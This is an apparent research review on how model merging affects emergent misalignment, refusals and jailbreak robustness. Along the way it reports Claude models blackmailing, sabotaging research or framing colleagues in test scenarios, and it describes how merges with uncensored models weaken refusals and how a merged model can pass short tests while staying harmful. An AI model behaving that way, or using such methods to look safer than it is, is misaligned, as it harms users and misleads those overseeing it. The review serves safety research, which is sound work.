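Jan Betley and colleagues discovered such a behavior when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to get cash quickly (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave broadly.

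Training on bad data other than code has the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight other domains, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct advice did not. When they asked the model trained on incorrect car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

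The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't be only a loss of refusals. Wang and colleagues traced much of it to one direction in the model's activations, which they call a "toxic persona". Adding that direction to the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehavior. The direction was active in every misaligned model they examined, whatever bad advice the model had learned from. This suggests that models trained on different subjects acquire a common change, like the c in the formula.

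Susceptibility varies widely between models, and researchers disagree about whether size explains it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both above 200 billion parameters, and a strong correlation with size. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship with size. On their scale, where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible behavior, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

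### The same share with two different partners

Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters that other researchers had released for studying emergent misalignment. For both Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used one adapter trained on bad medical advice and one trained on risky financial advice. Each adapter produces bad answers within its own domain (the trained behavior) and bad answers to general questions (the broad behavior). Their merging coefficient, the partner share, is the weight given to the second adapter.

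To measure the broad behavior, they asked the model eight general questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

They merged the medical adapter with either the financial adapter, which shares the broad behavior, or a benign adapter trained on an unrelated task. The table shows the percentage of the broad misalignment that remained, where 100% is the weighted average of the two parents' rates for the financial merge and the unmerged medical adapter's rate for the benign merge.

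| Model and partner | Partner share 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89 | 91 | 83 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92 | 86 | 88 | 83 | 92 | 91 |
| Llama, benign partner | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

With a misaligned partner, between 83% and 96% of the behavior survived at every partner share. With a benign partner, only 1% survived at an even mix on both models, whereas half would have remained if the behavior had faded in proportion to the partner share.

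The trained behavior also faded, but more slowly than the broad misalignment. When the benign partner made up 40% of the merge, the medical Qwen adapter kept 37% of its bad medical answers but only 10% of its broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà made this comparison for all four adapters at seven partner shares. The trained behavior survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 cases, and the broad misalignment did not survive significantly better in any. Most of the other six cases were at the ends of the range, where the merge had barely changed anything or had already removed both behaviors.

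This ordering is robust. On Llama, it held with both a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter as partners. Changing the judge's cutoffs left between 19 and 22 significant cases and no reversals. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 90% of 62 sampled answers.

Zhou and Rodolà also ran merges without rescaling the partner to match the adapter it diluted. The mathematics adapter again removed the broad behavior first, but the retrieval adapter, which they describe as strongly aligning, removed both behaviors at a share of just 10%. Evidently a partner can push the merged model away from a behavior as well as lack that behavior itself.

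A merged model may look safer than it is. Someone who mixes a suspect adapter into a benign model and then asks it general questions may find nothing wrong, even though the model still gives harmful medical advice.

An eight-question test can also miss changes in specific behaviors. Domingues and colleagues compared such a test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehavior, from deception to discrimination. The short test tracked the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much worse at showing which behaviors had changed. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the short test but shifted by 0.18 on discrimination in the longer one. A merged model that retains 1% of its broad misalignment on eight questions may therefore have changed in ways those questions don't detect.

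### Why the broad behavior fades first

Zhou and Rodolà tested one possible explanation, that the broad behavior depends on many small weight changes that merging easily overwhelms, by deleting entries from an adapter without merging it. When they kept only the largest quarter of the changes in the medical Qwen adapter, 74% of the broad behavior and 86% of the trained behavior remained. When they kept a random quarter, both vanished, so the large changes evidently carry both behaviors.

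Random deletion did separate the two behaviors, however. The idea behind this test is that a behavior with several backups in the weights should survive the loss of some of them. Suppose one behavior works as long as either of two weights survives, and another needs both. If each weight has a 60% chance of surviving, the chances for the two behaviors are

Either weight is enough: 1 − 0.4² = 0.84

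Both weights are needed: 0.6² = 0.36

Zhou and Rodolà kept random subsets of the adapter's entries, drawing three subsets at each of five sizes. The trained behavior survived better than the broad behavior in all 30 comparisons across the two models, significantly in 24. With 60% of the entries kept, about 30% of the trained behavior remained on Qwen and 20% on Llama, while the broad behavior never exceeded about 10%. They conclude that the adapter stores the trained behavior redundantly but not the broad behavior.

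But random deletion also makes the whole update smaller, and the two behaviors may simply differ in strength to begin with. Here is an example with invented numbers. Say the aligned model's log-odds of a misaligned answer are −7 for any question, or about one in a thousand, and the full medical adapter raises them to +4 on medical questions and −1 on general ones. If log-odds change in proportion to the update and the partner has no effect of its own, then at partner share s they are

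Medical: −7 + 11(1 − s)

General: −7 + 6(1 − s)

At s = 0.4 these come to −0.4 and −3.4, so the model gives misaligned answers to 40% of medical questions and 3% of general ones, compared with 98% and 27% with the full adapter. About 41% of the medical misbehavior and 12% of the general misbehavior therefore remain, close to the 37% and 10% that Zhou and Rodolà measured, even though nothing in the example is stored redundantly.

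Their comparison of merging methods gives this explanation some support. DARE, which scales up the changes that survive its random deletions, preserved both behaviors about as well as the straight average did. The random-deletion test, as they describe it, doesn't rescale the remaining changes, so some of the damage in that test probably came from shrinking the update and had little to do with which entries were lost.

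Both explanations predict that a behavior taught only indirectly will fade before the one taught directly. They differ on the remedy. If the problem is a narrow margin, strengthening the broad behavior before the merge should help it survive, even if the adapter doesn't store it more redundantly.

The merging method also affects the outcome. With a benign partner at a 10% share, the straight average kept 85% of Qwen's broad misalignment in this comparison, while TIES kept 48%. The first step of TIES, deleting the smallest changes, kept 76% when used alone. Most of the extra loss therefore seems to come from the later step, where TIES discards changes that go against the majority direction. TIES also kept less of the trained behavior than the straight average did, 66% against 85%.

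Soligo and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that general misalignment is more robust to perturbation than narrow misalignment. This result and Zhou and Rodolà's can both hold, though they seem opposed, because they rest on different comparisons. Soligo and colleagues compare two ways for a model to learn the bad advice, one that spreads to other subjects and one that stays within its domain. Zhou and Rodolà compare two behaviors of a single model that has already learned the general version. The general version could withstand perturbation better as a whole and still lose its effect on unrelated questions first.

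The "trained" questions also differ somewhat from the training data. They are the eight general questions moved to a hospital or a bank, so one asks what to do when bored while waiting in a bank, which isn't much like a request for investment advice. The experiment may therefore compare short-distance with long-distance generalization, and answers to questions closer to the training data might last longer than answers to either set.

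### An ability that neither parent has

Zhou and Rodolà also studied a useful ability that appears without direct training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. They run the other model on a prompt, record its activations and insert them at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question. In one test, the other model has learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle has to name the word. The oracle's training contains no task of this kind and no activations from fine-tuned models.

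Zhou and Rodolà merged an oracle trained only to classify activations with one trained only to answer questions about a model's instructions. Neither oracle named the secret word more than 9.5% of the time, and the merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. An oracle trained on both tasks together scored 23.7%. The best merge therefore did slightly better than either parent, but it recovered only about half of the joint oracle's ability to find secret words, compared with 84% of its classification skill.

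The missing part can be located geometrically. Let A and B be the updates of the two parents and J the update of the joint oracle. A weighted merge can produce only αA + βB, so Zhou and Rodolà looked for the α and β that minimize

‖J − αA − βB‖²

If A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and J is (1, 1, 2), the closest merge to J is (1, 1, 0). It accounts for a third of J's squared length, and no choice of coefficients can produce J's last component. For the real oracles, the best combination accounted for 37% of the squared length on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B.

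The component that no combination of the parents could reproduce scored 0% on every secret word when used alone. Gradually adding it to the best combination on Qwen raised accuracy almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%. Training on the two tasks together evidently changed the weights in ways that training on either one alone did not.

Safety training could have the same problem. Suppose a developer trains one adapter to refuse harmful requests in conversation and another to use software tools, then merges them. If refusing harmful requests during tool use depends on changes that only joint training produces, the merged model will lack those changes whatever coefficients the developer chooses.

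### How far good behavior generalizes

The discussion so far concerns bad behavior or a technical skill. To apply it to good behavior, we first need to know how far alignment training generalizes beyond its own examples without merging. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested this by placing Claude models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

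They first trained it on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, and the assistant behaved well in all of them. That lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant's answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. But 3 million tokens of quite different conversations, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma and is never tempted itself, did equally well.

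The advice data also generalized better. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on it scored best overall on misaligned behavior, ahead of those trained on the test-like scenarios. Among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that training, though, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Two models can therefore do equally well on a familiar test and behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

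Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. The Claude 4 models' safety training consisted mostly of conversations without tools, while the blackmail scenarios involved an AI acting through tools. Adding tool descriptions to the existing training conversations made the models improve faster on the scenarios, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. Also consistent with their view, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a research-sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

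These experiments used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rather than merging, but they show that good behavior on novel inputs is partly separable from good behavior on familiar ones. Merging could remove one and leave the other only if the two were at least partly separable.

### What follows for refusal

Let a be the change that alignment training makes to a pretrained model. If both parents are fine-tunes of the same aligned model, with further changes m and n, their even average is

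θ_pretrained + a + ½m + ½n

Both parents carry a, so their average keeps all of it, and on the third view refusals should survive. If one parent comes directly from the pretrained model, the average keeps only ½a. The same rule then explains why averaging preserves refusals in one case and dilutes them in the other, since an aligned original contributes refusals to the average and a pretrained model mostly doesn't.

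The rule also predicts that if fine-tuning has weakened the refusals of two downstream models in the same way, so that m and n contain the same damage, averaging the models will preserve that damage. Zhou and Rodolà's merges likewise preserved misalignment that both parents had. To repair the damage, a developer needs to merge with a model whose refusals are intact, such as the aligned original.

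In their 2024 paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues found that popular merging methods passed on misalignment along with expertise. The same concern applies to merges with models whose makers have deliberately removed their refusals. To address the problem, Hammoud and colleagues treat safety as one more skill to merge. They generate examples of safe behavior and of each model's specialty, then give both to merging methods that use data to choose the coefficients.

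One bad model can spoil a merge, yet a benign adapter can remove nearly all misalignment. These results are compatible because every adapter in Zhou and Rodolà's misalignment experiments sits on an aligned model, whose weights stay in the merge at full strength. Merging halves the bad adapter, which is then usually too weak to overcome that model's good behavior. When the partner never had safety training, merging instead halves the effect of the other model's safety training on the weights, which removes part of the good behavior itself.

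The effect on refusals of novel requests is less certain. If alignment training resembles emergent misalignment in this respect, interpolating with a model that doesn't refuse would first remove the refusals that the training produced indirectly, which are refusals of requests that are disguised or on unfamiliar subjects. Refusals of requests like the training examples would last longer, so a test of plain requests could miss the loss. Nobody has tested this by diluting a well-behaved adapter and measuring its behavior both near its training data and far from it.

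The parallel may not hold. Emergent misalignment is unusually easy to undo. Wang and colleagues removed it from a model trained on insecure code by training the model further on about 200 harmless examples, so merging may also remove it unusually quickly. Emergent misalignment also comes from narrow data, such as a few thousand examples of bad advice on one subject, whereas developers can train refusal on many subjects at once.

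The experiments also cover only LoRA adapters. Averaging whole models changes parts that these adapters leave alone, such as the layers that turn words into numbers and back. Zhou and Rodolà leave open whether the broad behavior would still fade first in that case.

The outcome of a merge may depend heavily on how a model learned to refuse. If training on ethical advice gives good behavior on unfamiliar inputs a wider margin than training on test-like scenarios does, that behavior should also hold up better when the model is merged with one that lacks it.

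## Whether a smooth path in loss means a smooth path in behavior

Low loss may not show how a merged model handles disguised harmful requests, even if both of the original models have been tested. Loss measures how well a model predicts one particular set of examples, and a set that resembles the training data may contain no such requests. This weakens the usual justification for trusting a merge, which is linear mode connectivity, the property that loss stays low along the straight line between two trained models.

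### The loss barrier

To measure connectivity, researchers compare the loss at each point of the path with a straight line between the losses of the two original models. The loss barrier is the largest excess over that line:

barrier = max over λ of { L(θ(λ)) − [(1 − λ)·L(θ_start) + λ·L(θ_end)] }

Suppose the earlier model has a loss of 0.40 and the later one 0.30, so the line passes through 0.35 at the midpoint. If the half-and-half model has a loss of 0.95, and no other point rises further above the line, the barrier is 0.60. If the whole path stays on or below the line, the barrier is zero. Two models are linearly connected when the barrier is zero or close to it.

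In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues described how two copies of a network with the same starting weights can be trained on the same data in different orders and still end up connected by a straight low-loss path (as explained by Qin, Qian and colleagues in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, 2022). Also in 2020, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues found that image models fine-tuned from one pretrained model were connected in this way, but that models trained from scratch had loss barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights.

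One cause of barriers is that different weights can compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units that outputs max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) computes the absolute value of x with weights of either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Averaging these weights gives (0, 0), and the network then outputs zero for every input. Swapping the two units in one network before averaging avoids this.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this idea to language models. They transformed both models in ways that leave their outputs unchanged, and trained the transformations to lower the loss along the path. For two separately trained Pythia models with a billion parameters each, the barrier fell from 4.60 to 0.23. Loss is a logarithm, so a barrier of 4.60 means that the worst model on the path typically assigns the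 correct next word about a hundredth of the probability that the originals do. At 0.23, it assigns about four fifths. The method worked less well for two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, which kept a markedly higher barrier.

Most merges of language models don't need such matching. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, name two situations in which researchers commonly observe linear connectivity: the models share the early part of their training, or someone has rearranged their weights to match. A pretrained model, its aligned version and the downstream models made from it share a great deal of training. (Yao and colleagues themselves connect separately trained models by curved paths, which are of no use for weight interpolation.)

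### Models that agree only on familiar inputs

A loss averaged over many examples can barely change even when the model's behavior on a few of them changes completely. Suppose one test example in a thousand is a harmful request paired with a refusal. If a merge raises the loss on those examples from 0.1 to 5, the average rises by only 0.0049, and anyone plotting it would still call the models connected.

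Behavior can also change steadily along a path that has no barrier. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the language model T5 on different datasets for the same task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. As they moved from the first copy's weights to the second's, performance on the first copy's dataset fell almost steadily and performance on the second's rose. No merged model did much worse than both originals.

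In other cases, barriers on familiar data do reveal differences on unfamiliar data. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined versions of BERT fine-tuned on the sentence task from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in a random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer. The models performed similarly on MNLI, the dataset used for fine-tuning. HANS, a diagnostic set, tests whether a model relies on shortcuts such as checking only for shared words. "The dog scared the cat" doesn't imply that the dog was scared by the cat, but a model using that shortcut will predict that it does.

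Juneja and colleagues interpolated between pairs of models drawn from the five that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS and the five that did worst. Models within each group were connected, but there was usually a barrier between a good model and a bad one, even in the loss on ordinary MNLI examples. Grouping the models by these barriers predicted their HANS scores much better than the sharpness of the loss around each model. Models that detect duplicate questions also fell into groups, which performed differently on questions with rearranged words. Longer training didn't generally move a model out of the bad group. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted across, while those far from it became more firmly part of their group.

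Fine-tuning two models from the same pretrained model therefore doesn't guarantee a connection between them. Qin and colleagues found good connections between T5 models fine-tuned on the same task, but they didn't select pairs that relied on opposite shortcuts. They also found that performance dropped significantly between small adapter modules that had started from different random weights. Merging separately trained adapters may therefore also hurt performance, although the adapters they tested were of an older type than LoRA.

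In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained image classifiers to rely on different cues. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and for some models they added a 3 × 3 box whose position indicated the category. Those models learned to rely on the box. Their accuracy fell substantially when the box was moved at random, while models trained without boxes performed as before. Curved low-loss paths connected the two kinds of model, but straight ones did not, even after the models' hidden units were matched.

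*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* calls two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' predictions unaffected. It argues that a loss barrier on the straight line between two models shows that they work differently, once symmetries are ruled out as the cause. Merging depends on the converse, that two models with no barrier between them work the same way, and this doesn't follow. In the WiSE-FT experiments, zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP had no accuracy barrier between them, yet one was much better on sketches. Similarly, a pretrained language model and its aligned version can have no loss barrier between them on general text even though the aligned model refuses harmful requests and the pretrained one mostly complies. Refusal has to appear somewhere on the line between them, and the loss on general text doesn't show where.

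### What safety training changes

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* by Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) offers a mechanism relevant to this path. They trained small language models on artificial instructions, each combining a task with the material it acts on. Neither part is harmful alone, but the combination can be, as when "design" is paired with "bomb" rather than "cycle". They then applied three kinds of safety training, and ran similar tests on Llama models where they could.

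All three kinds made small changes to the MLP layers, the parts of a language model that process each word's representation separately. The changes pushed unsafe inputs toward the layer's null space, the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero. Jailbreaks produced activations closer to those of safe inputs, so the changes largely failed to push them toward the null space.

Interpolation scales this change by λ, so if W is the old weight matrix and ΔW the change from safety training, the merged layer computes Wx + λΔWx. If ΔW only partly cancels the signal from a disguised request, shrinking it could make the model comply with that request while still refusing plain ones, as in the earlier toy scores. Later layers could reinforce or undo this effect, so only testing models along the path can show whether it occurs.

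### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured refusals along such a path in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They interpolated between the pretrained Llama-2-7B and its chat version and gave the models on the path 80 undisguised harmful requests from AdvBench. A program searched each answer for refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if it found none.

The two models normally use different prompt formats, so Peng and colleagues ran the whole path in each format. This removes the ambiguity around the ToxiGen drop at λ = 0.9. In both formats, the chat model was far safer than the pretrained one. In the chat format, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed flat near the chat model, so moving slightly toward the pretrained weights did not measurably reduce safety on these requests. The pretrained end of the curve is less reliable because, in the chat format, the pretrained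 model often repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, which the program mistook for refusal.

They then moved four aligned models in random directions, θ + αd, scaling d in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, so that at α = 0.1 the change is a tenth as large as the weights. Each model kept its original safety for some distance and then lost it abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a "safety basin". At the extremes, beyond about α = 0.4, the models counted as unsafe because they produced gibberish, which contains no refusal phrases. But at α = −0.25 the chat model still solved an arithmetic problem correctly and fluently began a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. The basin also appeared when the classifier Llama Guard 2 scored the answers.

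However, results along a random direction are weak evidence about a merge. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. A random step therefore moves the model almost no distance toward the pretrained weights or any particular fine-tune. The flat stretch on the interpolation path is more relevant, but it comes from one pair of models.

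The basin also depends on the input, so the same weights can sit well inside it for one prompt format and near its edge for another. To score the basin, Peng and colleagues change the weights at random by up to half their size, subtract each resulting model's ASR from 100%, and average the results, leaving out models that fail on every request. If five such models had ASRs of 0, 0, 20, 60 and 100%, the score would be (100 + 100 + 80 + 40)/4 = 80. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 scored 74 with its default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, and 21 without one.

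Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples took it out of the basin and raised its ASR on all 520 AdvBench requests from 0.2% to 85.2%. Fine-tuning it on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples left the rate at 0.2%. A steep edge to the basin would help explain why averaging repaired downstream models so well in Farn and colleagues' experiments, since moving a model just back inside could restore nearly all of its refusals. It would also make the choice of λ risky, because two values that give almost the same medical skill could lie on opposite sides of the edge.

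### Why old jailbreaks stop working

Peng and colleagues also tested the randomly changed models on existing jailbreaks found with GCG and PAIR. A small change to the weights often made these prompts fail, so some of the changed models looked much safer than the original. The Llama-2 result comes from only six prompts, four of which worked on the original model, but the same thing happened with Vicuna, another chat model.

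Merging changes the weights, so it can make old jailbreaks fail without making the model more robust. An attacker who searches for a jailbreak keeps the wordings that happen to work on one set of weights, and many of them only just work. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 wordings and ten succeed. After a small random change to the model, six of the ten might fail while six of the other 990 begin to succeed. Retrying the original ten would give a success rate of 40%, down from 100%, but the changed model has as many weak points as before, and a new search would find them.

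Peng and colleagues draw the same conclusion about defense. A developer could alter the weights slightly before each answer, but an attacker could then look for prompts that work on both the original and several altered copies. A merge released once is an easier target because its weights stay fixed while the attacker searches.

### What later work changed

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well as safety. Peng and colleagues had tested Llama-2 on three school and college subjects and thought that only safety had this shape. Chen and colleagues also found that basins grow with model size. For Qwen2.5-7B, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the AdvBench score unchanged at a small noise level.

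The remaining directions can do severe damage. When Chen and colleagues searched for the worst one, a very short step destroyed every ability they measured. Real fine-tuning fell between random directions and this worst case. The path from Qwen2.5-7B to an official later version of it closely resembled a random direction, with safety intact inside the basin. Training on general instructions gave a narrower and sharper basin. After ten steps of training on harmful answers, safety collapsed along the path while other skills survived. How far a model can move before it stops refusing therefore depends on the direction, and a merge moves it in one specific direction.

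Their most important result here is that the basins appeared mainly when they marked each answer right or wrong. When they instead scored the probability the model gave to the correct answer, the curve was smooth. A sharp change in behavior can therefore accompany a gradual change in loss.

A threshold alone can make ASR stay flat and then jump. Suppose the log-odds of refusing a request rise in a straight line from −4 in the pretrained model (λ = 0) to +6 in the aligned one (λ = 1), so that they equal 10λ − 4. A model that always gives its most likely answer refuses when λ is above 0.4 and complies when it is below. As λ falls from 1, its ASR on this request stays flat until 0.4, then jumps. But the probability of refusal falls throughout, from 99.8% at λ = 1 to 95% at λ = 0.7 and 73% at λ = 0.5. Peng and colleagues used deterministic answers, whereas chatbots usually choose their words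 partly at random. The rate of harmful answers from such a chatbot could rise twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%, within the part of the basin where deterministic answers show no change. Chen and colleagues argue that thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because within a basin the wording of the answers often changes while the final answer stays right. They also accept that a model's confidence may change inside the basin.

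Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, studied the direction from an unaligned model to its aligned version, which λ controls in set-up (a). The weights of the aligned Llama-2 could move a long way along this direction with the model staying safe, but only a short way in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. This agrees with the flat stretch that Peng and colleagues saw. The flat stretch can't continue all the way to the pretrained model, because that model complies with most harmful requests.

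Yang and colleagues go too far in concluding that directions at right angles to the alignment direction are the dangerous ones. They base this on harmful updates having a cosine similarity with it of only 0.0006, but almost every direction in so large a space is nearly at right angles to any given one, including the random directions that Peng and colleagues found to be harmless over some distance. Yang and colleagues' method, which penalizes the part of a fine-tuning update that doesn't follow the alignment direction, still works well. When a fifth of the training examples were harmful, it cut the share of unsafe answers from 46.8% to 6.0% and lowered accuracy on the task by one point.

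### Adding aligned parts to an unaligned model

Both the basin picture and the toy calculations suggest that using more of the aligned model's weights should produce more refusals. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) found exceptions in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. They took two models without the relevant safety training, replaced some of each model's weights with those of an aligned counterpart, and tested the hybrids on harmful requests that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered.

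The MLP layers accounted for most of the effect. In Zong and colleagues' largest test, on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a hybrid with all the aligned MLP weights refused 61 of 100 harmful requests, and one with all the aligned attention weights refused 8. The complete aligned model refuses all 100 because the researchers selected only requests that it refused. The two hybrids together refused at most 69 different requests, so refusing at least 31 of them depends on a combination of parts or on weights outside both groups.

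They then divided the MLP layers into blocks of four and added the aligned blocks one at a time, choosing at each step the block that gave the most refusals. The table shows the results for the reasoning model.

| Requests | 1 block | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt (30) | 7 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 19 |
| SGXSTest (30) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
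| AdvBench (30) | 10 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 27 |
| Larger set (100) | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 |

Refusals fell at some step in five of the six smaller sequences, counting three similar tests on a Llama model. Most of the drops are small enough to be chance. The procedure also exaggerates them, because the early steps pick the best of several blocks, which favors lucky results, while the last step has only one option. The falls from 24 to 19 here and from 8 to 4 on the Llama model are harder to dismiss. The aligned MLP weights also made the reasoning model refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests, so some of the refusal the hybrid gained was indiscriminate.

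Zong and colleagues replaced blocks completely instead of averaging them. In effect, each block had its own λ of 0 or 1, whereas plain interpolation uses the same λ for every block. Their results show that blocks interact, so a layer that improves safety in one combination may reduce it in another. This matters for methods such as SafeMERGE that average only some layers. The results don't show that refusals ever fall as a shared λ rises.

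### Whether safety has directions of its own

If refusal occupied separate directions in the weights, a developer could avoid the problem by keeping those directions at full strength and averaging everything else. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find them.

Ponkshe and colleagues sorted the alignment update into directions from strongest to weakest, then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers. The two resulting updates overlapped equally with the strongest directions, whereas the harmful one should have overlapped more if those directions were specific to safety. Keeping only the part of each update in those directions improved mathematics, or increased harmful answers, more than keeping an equally large part in random directions. The strongest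 directions seem to be ones in which any training changes behavior efficiently.

They then tried to remove the harmful behavior from a model trained on four-fifths mathematics and one-fifth harmful answers. Deleting the strong alignment directions from the update made the model less harmful, but no faster than deleting random directions did, and it damaged the model's performance in mathematics more.

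This fits with LoX, where adding just six strong directions restored refusal of plain requests, but strengthening them further made the model's answers curt. The directions can be enough for refusal and still affect much else. The result is harder to reconcile with *AsFT*, which protects safety by favoring the alignment direction. This may be because *AsFT* applies its penalty during training, when the model can still learn the task another way, while Ponkshe and colleagues edit an update after training. A merge also happens after training, so the experiment by Ponkshe and colleagues is the closer comparison.

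A developer also can't reliably predict the effect of a merge from the slope at the pretrained model. In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) predicted how adding a small part of one task vector would change an image model already fine-tuned on another task. The predicted change had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the real one when they used the slope at the fine-tuned model, but only 0.12 when they used the slope at the pretrained model. The prediction worked somewhat better in small trials on language models, but the difference is large enough that measuring the merge itself is safer.

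### What a missing barrier guarantees

A zero barrier guarantees that, on the examples used to measure it, a merged model's loss never exceeds the weighted average of the two original losses. Suppose those examples are harmful requests paired with refusals, and the loss is the negative log of the model's probability of refusing. Two sibling models that each have a loss of 0.1 refuse with a typical probability of about 90%. If there is no barrier between them, every weighted average of the two models also has a loss of at most 0.1 and refuses at least as reliably. If one sibling is instead a pretrained model with a loss of 5, a refusal probability of 0.7%, a zero barrier guarantees only a loss of at most 2.55 at λ = 0.5, which corresponds to a refusal probability of 8%. The merged model might do far better, but connectivity gives no reason to expect it.

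The guarantee is nearly useless unless both models already refuse the requests in question, and it covers only the kind of request in the test set. A developer could follow Lubana and colleagues' approach and measure a separate barrier for each change to the input, such as translating a request or placing it inside a programming task. That would work for natural shifts, where a fixed test set can represent future inputs. But an attacker searching for jailbreaks writes them after the merge, so no test set prepared in advance can contain them.

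## Whether merged models that refuse plain requests also resist jailbreaks

Most of the evidence that averaging preserves refusal, including Farn and colleagues' results, comes from static tests of plain harmful requests. Ma and colleagues also tested their merged models with jailbreaks, using a benchmark they call SkillSafe-Bench. Jailbreaks succeeded most of the time against some merges that refused nearly every plain request, but the aligned models used to make those merges were usually about as easy to jailbreak.

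### The experiment

Ma and colleagues started with three aligned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and separately added two task vectors to each. One vector came from fine-tuning the model on mathematics problems, and the other from a public "uncensored" version of the model, whose makers had removed its refusals. They used four merging methods (task arithmetic, linear averaging, TIES and DARE-TIES) and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1, producing 120 merges.

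Ma and colleagues gave every merge the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection, once each and scored the answers with two automatic judges. Their main adaptive test, a gradient-based search, took about three hours per model for 50 requests, so they ran it only on selected merges, with 50 requests chosen at random from the 400. They repeated the search for each of these merges, so low scores can't come from jailbreaks found on one model failing on another.

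The merging method hardly mattered, as the four methods' ASRs on plain requests were within 3.5 points of one another at any given coefficient. This similarity is not very informative, because with a single task vector, linear averaging and task arithmetic are the same formula, and TIES has no conflicts between vectors to resolve. Linear averaging and task arithmetic still differed by up to 2.6 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise in the static test.

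The table shows the ASR in percent for task arithmetic, with the aligned original at λ = 0.

| Model and added vector | Test | λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | Plain (400) | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| | Gradient attack (50) | 48 | 38 | – | 28 | – | 36 |
| Qwen, uncensored | Plain | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
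| | Gradient attack | 48 | 40 | – | 54 | – | 58 |
| Llama, mathematics | Plain | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| | Gradient attack | 22 | 6 | – | 12 | – | 10 |
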